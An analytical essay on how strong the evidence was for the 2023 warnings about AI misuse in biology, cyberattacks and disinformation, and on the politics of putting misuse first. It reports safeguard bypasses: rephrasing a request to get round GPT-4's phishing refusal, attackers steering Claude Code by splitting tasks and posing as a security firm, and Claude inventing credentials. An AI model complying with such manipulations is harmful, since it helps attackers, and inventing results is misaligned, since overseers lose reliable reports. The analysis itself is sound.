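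By the end of the third year the evidence was less clear. Models had become better than most specialists at answering difficult virology questions, which supports the part of his forecast about knowledge. Anthropic also believed that its newest model could help people with basic training make a known weapon, although the company was judging its own model against its chief executive's prediction. No published experiment had shown that AI could guide such people through the whole process.

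The forecast was therefore right about the direction of change but probably too early about what beginners could do with a model's help. It cannot be called false, because Amodei predicted a substantial risk, not a certainty. The laboratory trial is stronger evidence against the two-year version of the forecast than the three-year version, because the models released in the third year were much more capable than those the participants used.

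### After the null results

The 2024 trials gave proposers and governments a reason to soften their claims about existing chatbots. The claim most open to question came from the Bletchley summit's discussion group on misuse, which had said that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" to design biological weapons. The small, uncertain gains in OpenAI's trial are compatible with that claim, but neither trial established it.

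Biology nonetheless remained in the main official texts that followed, including the European Union's code of practice and the British announcement of the renamed AI institute, both from 2025. Nothing in either text suggests that the null results changed what governments wanted tested. A government could defend that choice by pointing out that two small trials of 2023 models could reveal little about later ones.

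Mouton and colleagues called it "prudent" to monitor future developments, and OpenAI thought future systems might provide sizeable benefits to attackers. The convenience explanation predicts that people will transfer a claim to the next model after a null result, but this is weak evidence of convenience here, because Amodei and the proposers of rules for frontier AI had been warning mainly about future models before the trials. Later virology results showed that they were right to expect rapid improvement in models' biological knowledge.

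The trials did change the standard of evidence. In 2023, researchers could support a warning about biological weapons with an hour-long classroom exercise. By 2026, Righetti was asking for large randomised trials about every six months; four new frontier models had appeared while his own trial was running. He also wanted separate studies of whether AI helps teams of experts, since a trial of beginners cannot represent them. He wanted companies to develop safeguards before a trial found large uplift, because starting then would be too late.

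## Cyberattacks and disinformation: the evidence in 2023 and since

Biological attacks are very rare, so researchers have to use trials with harmless stand-ins to estimate how much a chatbot would help an attacker. Fraud, hacking and propaganda are common, so researchers can also study real cases. Failure also sets the attacker back less. Someone whose fraudulent email gets no answer can try the next address a second later, whereas a team that spoils a virus culture may lose weeks. A model can therefore increase these harms just by reducing the time, effort or money each attempt takes, even if the attempts are no better than before.

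### Phishing and malware in early 2023

Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's models to write tailored phishing emails to more than 600 British members of parliament, though he does not report sending any. He had GPT-4 write a short program to collect the MPs' Wikipedia pages, and GPT-3.5 condensed each page into a biography. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse requests for phishing emails, so he asked it to describe the features of an effective one and put the best into his instructions. One email praised a Labour MP's grasp of European affairs, mentioned the MP's trade-union family and asked the MP to open an attached report.

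Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity, and the main steps took him a few hours. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. He thought parts of the emails were contrived and did not measure how many people would fall for them, but his argument depended more on cost than on quality. If one tailored email in 1,000 earns a fraudster $500, each email is worth 50 cents on average. A fraudster who spends $10 worth of time on each email will lose money unless the targets are unusually rich, but at one cent an email, almost anyone is worth targeting.

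An older experiment supports the point about cost. According to Hazell, a 2018 system called SNAP_R wrote phishing tweets six times as fast as a person, with a similar click rate. The experiment was small, and building the system took considerable expertise that chatbot users don't need. Hazell also cited Darktrace, a security company, which reported that novel social-engineering attacks (attempts to trick people into giving access) on its customers rose 135 per cent between January and February 2023. Darktrace attributed the increase to chatbots. The timing fits, but the figure covers only one month, comes from a company that sells protection, and cannot show who or what wrote the messages.

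There was less evidence on malware. In *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware*, written for the security company CyberArk, Shimony and Tsarfati (2023) reported that people could easily use ChatGPT to make polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its form. Ho and colleagues cited this post alongside Jacob Steinhardt's forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, which mentions in passing that people had already made such malware with ChatGPT. The two sources may therefore rest on the same demonstration.

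Other writers doubted that such code added much. Hazell persuaded GPT-4 to write a simple program that would download and run a malicious file, but he said this did not show that models could design sophisticated malware. He thought most of the AI-written code that hackers were discussing was almost certainly weaker than malware already available online. In January, the security specialist Bruce Schneier similarly wrote in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023) that the code wasn't that good, though it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities. Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* (2023), an assessment by another security company, rated cybercriminals a more immediate threat than states that might use ChatGPT for espionage or disruptive attacks.

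By the summer of 2023, there was reasonable evidence that chatbots made phishing cheaper and gave less skilled hackers some help. There was no comparable evidence about attacks on critical infrastructure, which Ho and colleagues had also mentioned. That October, British officials judged the cyber uplift from current models "limited", which was an accurate description of the evidence.

### Hackers who delegate the work

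*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested personalised phishing on human subjects, which Hazell had not done. It concluded that automated phishing is almost always more profitable than traditional phishing, provided attackers can recover the cost of building the system, and that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they benefit defenders.

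By 2025 attackers were using models to break into networks as well as to write emails. In mid-September Anthropic detected a campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool, in this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

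The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. Claude then looked for valuable databases, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. Claude sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have extracted secrets that were public, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

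This is Anthropic's account of the misuse of its own product. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, when the true rate was often several per second. The share of the work Claude did also doesn't measure uplift, because a state's hackers might have broken into the same organisations without it, more slowly or with more staff.

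Anthropic's later reports suggest that the method spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it.

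In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and stole data from about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Recorded Future had expected criminals to be a more immediate threat than states, and by 2026 Anthropic was finding both.

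Anthropic tried to assess how much AI had helped the attackers in these cases from the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It judged that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, and concluded that high-risk attackers now differed from low-risk ones in how they orchestrated their tools rather than in technical skill. Both findings are expert judgements without a comparison group. Anthropic chose the 2026 cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such attacks are.

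### The simulated attack

Independent tests make the claim of greater capability more credible. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 against a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Two years earlier, according to the institute, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

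The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack in six of ten attempts. The earlier version had finished in three of ten, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The difference between the two Mythos versions could be chance. If they were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear in about one in four such comparisons. The newer version's results on a second simulated attack are better evidence of improvement, because it finished in three of ten attempts and no model had finished that attack before.

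Nobody was defending either network. The model started with access and was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The institute also tracked how quickly models were improving by measuring the length of the cyber tasks they could complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain because the institute had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

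In 2023 Steinhardt guessed, very roughly, that a model in 2030 would be able to do several days of human work before it needed correction. Twenty hours is two and a half working days, so Mythos Preview had come close to his estimate four years early, though on an undefended network and in a minority of attempts.

### OpenAI's "Critical" model

OpenAI's evidence concerned better-protected targets. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification, the first time the company had given it to any model. Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

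- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working code to exploit them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws. It might have encountered those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In assessments led by experts, it wrote an attack that ran commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a protected operating system.

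These results are more worrying than success on a simulated network because the software was real and hardened, but they do not show how Astra would fare against an organisation whose security staff were watching for it. OpenAI's announcement describes success against one browser and one operating system, while the first condition requires "many" systems. OpenAI was also judging its own model and had mixed incentives, because the classification brought stricter safeguards and delays but also advertised how capable the model was.

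The classification describes what Astra can do, but its users can't necessarily obtain all of it. When testers tried to get round its restrictions on cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI also has further filters behind the model's own refusals. The company planned safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself, so even in cybersecurity, misuse was not its only concern.

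The narrower cyber warning of 2023, about cheaper phishing and help for low-skilled hackers, was supported by evidence at the time and has since proved too modest. The broader warning about powerful cyberweapons relied on a demonstration and a forecast, but models have since developed much as the forecast suggested. The warning about harm to critical infrastructure has the least support. The attackers in Anthropic's cases mainly stole data, and the closest case to physical disruption was one criminal group's claim that it could control the current in an energy company's home car chargers.

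### Disinformation: a forecast and an experiment

Both 2023 blueprints cited *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) on disinformation. The paper, by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, assessed how propagandists might come to use language models. The researchers had held a workshop on the subject in October 2021, over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its release did not prompt their research. However, Ho and colleagues cited the paper to support a claim about the present, for which a forecast is weak evidence.

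In 2023, disinformation, unlike biological misuse, was also the subject of an experiment that compared a model's work with people's. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed recruited participants tweets written by Twitter users and by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and asked them to decide whether each tweet was accurate and whether a person or a machine had written it.

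Participants in one study could not tell GPT-3's tweets from tweets written by people. GPT-3's disinformation was more compelling than people's, but its accurate information was also easier to understand. The same model could help a propagandist or a public health campaign. The study's preprint appeared in January 2023, early enough for both blueprints to cite it, but neither did.

The experiment was good evidence about the quality of the text, but it could not show how far a false tweet would spread or whether anyone would act on it. Much of the public warning was about quantity. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023), published eight days before the Security Council debate, described a "near-certain rise in misinformation" and reported estimates that AI might soon produce 99 per cent or more of all information online.

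### The sceptics' reply

In October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier answered these warnings in *Misinformation reloaded?*, a commentary based on existing research in communication, psychology and political science. They called the fears "overblown" and argued that people who wanted to mislead others already had plenty of false material but too small an audience for it. Someone who reads 100 posts a day will still read 100 if the number of false posts online rises from a million to 100 million. The posts they see depend on whom they follow, what the platforms promote and what they want to believe.

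The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises similar arguments about quality and personalisation. More polished text may not suit a propagandist who wants to sound authentic. A model can write a different message for every voter, but it does little to improve the systems that deliver each message to the right person. Research also suggested that tailored messages have limited effects on most recipients because people do not pay attention to them. According to this account, the idea that AI would make content more persuasive was unproven.

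The argument about quantity is strong, and it shows the weakness of the 99 per cent estimate, because content can mislead only the people who see it. The argument about quality was weaker even in 2023, because Spitale and colleagues had already found GPT-3's false tweets more compelling than human ones. The sceptics were also thinking mainly of posts and targeted messages, which people scroll past. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate has chosen to read its answer, and the company that runs the chatbot already has an audience. Small average effects do not rule out harm either, because a false story that misleads only a few people may still matter in a very close election or lead one of them to violence.

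### Persuading a participant and persuading a country

The 2024 elections made this dispute more important. About 1,500 experts and policymakers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2024 report on global risks ranked misinformation and disinformation first for the next two years. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay again called such concerns overblown in light of the available evidence, and advised readers to worry more about people than about AI systems. They were two of the three original sceptics and were extending their earlier argument, so their paper does not independently confirm it. The survey is no stronger as evidence, because it records what its respondents feared.

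To find out whether AI changed an election result, researchers would need to know who saw the AI-generated material, what else those people saw, and how they would have voted without it. They cannot determine this by counting fake videos.

Later evidence gives less support to the claim that AI's persuasive power is unproven. In experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026, AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are important because they are a form of behaviour, whereas a participant may lose nothing by reporting a changed opinion in a questionnaire. But an AI that can persuade people to give money is not necessarily spreading falsehoods, and the result would be as useful to an honest charity as to someone spreading disinformation.

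Such a result is not enough to predict the effect on a population, which also depends on how many people read the message. Suppose a human campaigner's message changes the minds of three in 100 people who read it carefully, and an AI's message changes five. If everyone in a country of a million voters read the message, the AI would win over 20,000 more people than the campaigner. If only one voter in 200 read it, the difference would be 100, and opponents with the same AI might win some of those back. Persuasion experiments measure the share of readers who change their minds, while the sceptics' main argument concerns the effect on the whole electorate.

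Propagandists are trying to use AI to influence people. Anthropic's 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse, including influence operations, and the users it describes include state propaganda institutions. An AI company can see what such users ask its model to write, but it has much less information about who reads the result and none about how those readers vote.

One claim in the 2023 disinformation warning, that a model could write falsehoods at least as convincing as a person's, had experimental support at the time, and later work on persuasion has made it more plausible. There was little evidence in 2023 for the larger claim, that cheap and convincing falsehoods would change what whole populations believe or how they vote. The persuasion experiments and Anthropic's cases have not supplied that evidence, because they did not measure effects on that scale.

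## The political advantages of putting misuse first

By November 2023 there was reasonable evidence that chatbots made phishing cheaper and could write convincing falsehoods, but no trial had shown that a chatbot helped anyone make a biological weapon. Yet biological weapons were near the top of most official lists of harms that autumn, and disinformation was missing from some. Because the order did not follow the strength of the evidence, it is reasonable to suspect that political convenience influenced it.

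That suspicion covers three claims, each needing its own evidence. The first is that proposers picked risks that states could agree on, which is ordinary diplomacy. The second is that they feared superintelligence but presented the fear in terms officials would accept, which is closer to concealment. The third is that AI companies gained from the emphasis on misuse and encouraged it, which would be a conflict of interest.

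### Risks that states could agree on

The diplomatic claim has three premises:

1. An international body needs the consent of states with different values.
2. Those states agree more readily about misuse than about superintelligence or bias.
3. Proposers knew this and chose their subject accordingly.

The first is hard to dispute, and one of the summer's blueprints explicitly states the third. Trager and colleagues wrote that threats to public safety are an area where all states have "a great deal of shared values and interests", and gave this as a reason for focusing on the risks of frontier AI.

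The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, made a similar argument in *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, which proposed a forum under the G20 group of large economies. SCSP thought states shared "broadly common ground" on stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing generative AI for anything from fraud to bioterrorism. It ruled out a treaty, partly because the United States rarely ratifies them, and preferred standards that national regulators could adopt.

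But SCSP also thought that countries generally agree on preventing discrimination, citing the wide acceptance of the UN convention against racial discrimination. It also wanted the forum to cover biased systems and foreign influence operations. If SCSP was right, a search for common ground could have settled on bias as easily as on pathogens. The second premise therefore explains why misuse came before superintelligence better than it explains why misuse came before bias.

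Biological weapons had one advantage over bias, because a body of law about weapons and terrorists already existed. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling them, and a 2004 Security Council resolution obliges every state to keep them from non-state groups. A minister could condemn AI-assisted bioterrorism without accepting any new principle. CSIS wrote that all the countries at Bletchley Park were parties to the convention (Israel, which attended, was not) and expected them to agree fairly easily on measures against dangerous biological agents.

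The summit's treatment of cyberattacks is stronger evidence for the convenience explanation. In Washington, much of the concern about AI and cybersecurity was about China, including industrial espionage and the theft of AI companies' secrets. At Bletchley Park, where China was a guest, the discussion seemed to CSIS to cover only non-state attackers. CSIS thought an argument between rivals would have been out of place after such an effort to invite China. This is an observer's inference, but there was no reason in the evidence to leave out states.

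Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, partly supports the argument. He wrote that China, Russia and the United States would tend to agree that nuclear proliferation is harmful, whereas scholars and policymakers still dispute the long-term existential risks of AI. An agency meant to address those risks would struggle to decide what they were. But he also thought states were unlikely to agree on security, since they had failed to agree even on autonomous weapons, and he advised the UN to concentrate on non-military uses of AI. An organiser who followed that advice and wanted only consensus would have chosen technical standards or help for developing countries.

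States may also agree that something is terrible without agreeing to do much about it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectors. In the United States, concern about biological misuse survived the change of president better than staffing and funding did. Federal budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half in 2025, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). President Trump's administration also cut staff with expertise in the field early in his second term. By August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its defences again, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Trump had revoked Biden's order, but his own AI Action Plan kept measures on DNA synthesis. One of these measures would help suppliers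 share data to spot fraudulent or malicious customers, according to the Center for Health Security.

The diplomatic claim is well supported for Trager's group and for the choice of subject at Bletchley Park. It is not a criticism of the people involved unless they also exaggerated the danger, because it is sensible to choose the most tractable of several real problems.

### Superintelligence in terms officials would accept

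According to the second claim, some authors feared superintelligence most but talked to officials about misuse, because they expected officials to dismiss the fear of superintelligence and saw that misuse could justify much the same rules.

The first step is consistent with what some of the people involved did. Yoshua Bengio signed the statement on extinction and then co-wrote a blueprint that began its account of the risks with misuse. Dario Amodei signed the statement and then asked senators to concentrate on misuse, especially of biology. He also came closest to confirming the last step, when he told the senators that dealing with nearer risks could be practice for dealing with distant ones.

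The middle step is weaker, because some American officials were told explicitly about existential risk. The best account of this is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). That April, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the document was not yet final. In September, Alstott testified openly to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially those involving biology. Senator Mitt Romney responded that such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

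Alstott was thus using biology as an example of existential risk, not as a disguise for it. An engineered pandemic is one of the few scenarios in which anyone can describe, step by step, how AI might help kill a very large number of people, so a speaker who fears extinction has an honest reason to mention it. A Senate forum in December 2023, titled "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", took evidence on biological weapons.

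Officials found misuse easier to fit into what they already knew. In the late 1990s, Congress had made it illegal, in narrow circumstances, to share bomb-making instructions, although Semafor noted that the law did not seem very effective. There was no comparable precedent for an AI system that might escape its developers' control.

The simplest reply to the second claim is that a person can worry about both misuse and loss of control. Someone might expect a terrorist to misuse AI within three years and a loss of control within fifteen, and reasonably raise the earlier danger first. Proving concealment would require evidence such as private messages in which an author admitted not believing the warning about misuse. Neither Bengio nor Amodei hid the larger fear of losing control, so their record shows only that they chose to emphasize misuse. Finding out why each of them did so would require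 drafts and correspondence, or candid interviews.

### What companies stood to gain

The commercial claim also has several parts:

1. If the main danger is a malicious user, people blame the user more and the company that built the product less.
2. If the danger lies in the most capable models, governments will write rules that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot.
3. Companies encouraged talk of misuse for these reasons.

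After Altman urged Congress to require licences for advanced AI, two senators included the idea in a legislative framework in 2023. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies would be able to comply, so licensing would entrench "existing monopolies". Mike Levine, a spokesman for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, said such rules would instead burden companies with vast resources and give start-ups and independent researchers an advantage, because they build less dangerous systems.

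Levine and Raji could both be right, but about different firms. If a licence costs $5 million in tests and paperwork, it takes 0.5% of a $1 billion budget but 50% of a $10 million budget, so requiring it of both firms hurts the small one far more. If a compute threshold exempts the small firm, only the large one pays, as Levine said. But a small firm that wants to catch up has to cross the threshold eventually, and then it faces the cost that Raji described.

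Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, gave three reasons why companies might want international rules. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than many. A company under strict rules at home wants its foreign rivals to face them too. And a disaster anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry, as the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima did for nuclear power. A company would get most of these benefits whichever danger had persuaded governments to act.

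The commercial advantage most specific to emphasising misuse is that it favours companies that sell access to their models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, over a company such as Meta, which had published the weights of Llama 2. A company that sells access can block a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. CSIS observed that the scepticism about open models at Bletchley Park seemed to be aimed almost entirely at Llama 2. The scepticism also had a technical basis, because researchers had removed Llama 2's safeguards for about $200.

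The industry was also divided. In June 2023 Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", although critics counted Anthropic among the likely winners. A warning about malicious users may spare a company some blame, but it also prompts governments and customers to ask what the company is doing to stop them. So there is good evidence for the second premise if the threshold is low or newcomers want to compete at the frontier, but much less for the third, because a company can benefit from a warning it sincerely believes.

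### Test tubes at the White House

In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. The New York Times reports that the chatbot gave accurate instructions and told him which raw materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. The colleague was apparently Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector who led the biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific and who brought a dozen test tubes to a briefing beside the West Wing that year. The newspaper wrote in April 2026 that the demonstration had happened nearly three years earlier, so it probably came before Biden's executive order.

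The box was memorable but weak evidence of uplift. It showed that a chatbot could name the right ingredients and that an expert could obtain them, but not that an amateur could have assembled them or that a search engine would have failed to produce the same list. Sceptics quoted in the article raise both points, saying that chatbots repeat what is already on the internet and that making a deadly virus takes years of practical experience.

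Casagrande had better evidence than the box, most of it unpublished. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), prepared for the Senate forum that December, he wrote that Anthropic had first approached his company to test its models, and that the work with AI developers began in February 2023. His team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of a biological attack and asked each at least ten times, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes but answered almost every question accurately at least once.

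The team also asked more than a dozen questions, a total of 10,000 times, of versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that a study one year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that one a year later might find models that could give an attacker real help. The results are evidence of a trend in what models know, and they gave officials a reason to worry about the next generation.

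Casagrande described the lack of a large enough comparison to establish how much the models helped someone misuse biology as a "major shortcoming". He also told senators about early results from RAND's trial, in which Gryphon had taken part. Teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams without one, but had done no better on the scientific side. He called this finding preliminary because the trial had few teams. RAND's report, published the following month, found no significant difference overall, but senators had already heard the more worrying result.

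Anthropic was briefing officials too. Fox News reported that Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that everyone who had heard his company's assessment "found the results disquieting". Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, later recalled that the administration had been "very alert" to biological misuse, according to AlterNet. He was advising Anthropic by then, but his recollection fits the order, which covered biology in more detail than any other harm.

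These briefings make the evidence explanation more plausible than the published studies alone would. Officials had heard from specialists who had spent months testing the models, and had reason to take them seriously. But the tests had no comparison group, and the box may have influenced the officials as well.

### Fellows, grants and a draft order

People also brought the argument into government by working there. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators leading on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI companies, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

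Open Philanthropy had financial ties to the industry. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Those named rejected the charge:

- **Horizon.** Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and did not direct fellows to particular offices.
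- **Open Philanthropy.** Levine said it had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, and called it "misguided" to think that money motivated its funders or grantees. Moskovitz pledged to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy.
- **The senators.** Blumenthal's office said he made his own decisions. Todd Young's office said that its fellow worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy.

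An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates the denial about screening. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

RAND's influence on the executive order was more direct. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made this charge in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged helping the White House with the order. Citing a second Politico report, from December 2023, he added that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the duty to report and the provisional compute thresholds. Cruz also wrote that the order included all six recommendations from a senior RAND official's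 testimony to Congress. He reported that a RAND spokesperson had described the organisation's part as initial recommendations for some provisions.

The letter is partisan, and much of it accuses the Biden administration of using AI safety as a pretext for censorship. But its claims about how the order was drafted rest on cited reporting and RAND's own statements. Those claims help explain why the dangers the order addresses resemble those in research papers by people who worried about catastrophic risk.

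Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on advanced AI in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. RAND's spokesman said the money had no bearing on its recommendations. The two grants suggest an explanation that does not require bad faith. A pathogen designed with a chatbot's help is a problem for both AI and biosecurity, so researchers already working on both would naturally notice the danger before others and would have colleagues ready to study it.

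Much of this network was older than ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy had funded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) since 2019. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes how Matheny, CSET's founding director, later worked in Biden's White House and recruited Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan replied that he had complied with all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner also acknowledged a fair objection to its own story, that donors often support people who already agree with them.

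Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Washington had too few staff who understood the technology. When legislators suddenly needed advice in 2023, people with a developed view of catastrophic risk were available to give it, though the staff shortage explains their access to legislators better than it explains their beliefs.

### The opposite view: away from present harms

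Some critics saw the change of 2023 differently. The *Nature* editorial of June 2023 objected that talk of an AI doomsday distracted from the risks of AI already in use. Civil-society groups made a similar objection at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. According to CSIS, most of those in town were not on the guest list and met at the British Library instead, and many argued that powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety.

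Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made the best-known version of this criticism in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Harris also warned of an existential risk that comes from misuse and doesn't involve superintelligence. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) records her warning that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity".

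These critics put terrorists using chatbots and machines beyond human control in the same category of speculative disaster. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". His complaint had a basis in official policy, because he had co-written the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint was the Biden administration's main statement on AI before ChatGPT, and it was about protecting people from harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. If the Blueprint is taken as the starting point, attention in Washington began with bias rather than superintelligence and then moved towards catastrophe.

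The way disinformation is categorised affects how decisions about it are described. Raji listed misinformation among the present harms that a focus on existential danger would push aside, while the two summer blueprints treated deliberate disinformation as misuse. When the British organisers dropped misinformation from the summit's scope, it was accurate to say both that they had narrowed the list of misuses and that they had neglected a present harm.

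The critics were right that the summit's organisers chose to exclude bias. It is less clear that attention to catastrophe reduced attention to bias overall. Biden's order covered discrimination at length, and the G7 code included it in the list of risks to test for. RAND's spokesman argued that analysts can discuss catastrophic and immediate risks at the same time. Venkatasubramanian replied that Congress cannot, because it gives technology so little time that advocates may "get one shot". That is plausible for legislation, but Congress passed no general AI law on either subject in 2023, so there is no clear case from that year of one displacing the other.

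### ChatGPT's visibility

The release of ChatGPT may partly explain the change without any new experiment or political calculation, because officials who had tried the chatbot could easily imagine a criminal using it. Wide access to AI also matters more to misuse than to superintelligence. Trager and colleagues called ChatGPT the fastest-growing product in history and pointed out that many people in many countries could gain access to a trained model, because running one takes much less computing power than building one.

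Visibility explains the timing well, along with the concern about scams and false news, which anyone could try for themselves, but it doesn't explain the concern about biology. A person who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 would have seen invented facts and biased answers long before anything to do with pathogens. If visibility alone had determined the agenda, present harms should have come first. The briefings and the funded research matter because specialists had to tell officials about the biological danger.

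### Rules that serve both fears

A government may also not have needed to decide which danger was greater, because several measures work against both misuse and loss of control. Testing is the clearest example. Trager and colleagues observed that nobody can reliably distinguish misuse from other uses at a technical level, since a security firm and a criminal may ask a model to find the same software flaw. One test therefore shows both what a criminal could obtain from the model and what the model could do if it acted against its makers' wishes.

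| Measure | Against misuse | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing capabilities before release | Shows what a malicious user could obtain | Shows what the model could do by itself |
| Compute threshold | Covers large new models but misses small or copied ones | Covers the largest training runs |
| Protecting a model's weights | Stops thieves from removing the safeguards | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
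| Refusals and monitoring of users | Blocks many harmful requests | Does little if the model acts without a request |
| Screening orders for DNA | Stops some attackers when they try to buy materials | Helps only if a model tries to order DNA |
| Research on controlling AI | Helps mainly by making refusals more reliable | Addresses the central problem |

This explains several features of the texts that convenience and evidence do not. Biden's definition could list two dangers of misuse alongside one of loss of control because companies would report the same training plans and test results for all three. A drafter could put either misuse or loss of control first without changing the remedy. Compute thresholds appealed even to people who had neither in mind. SCSP, for example, wanted to use one to decide which states and companies would have a full vote in its forum.

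The search for agreement among states explains better than shared measures why misuse so often came first. Some proposals also suit only one of the two risks. Preventing phishing would not justify giving one world laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI, and screening DNA orders would do little about a system that deceives its developers.
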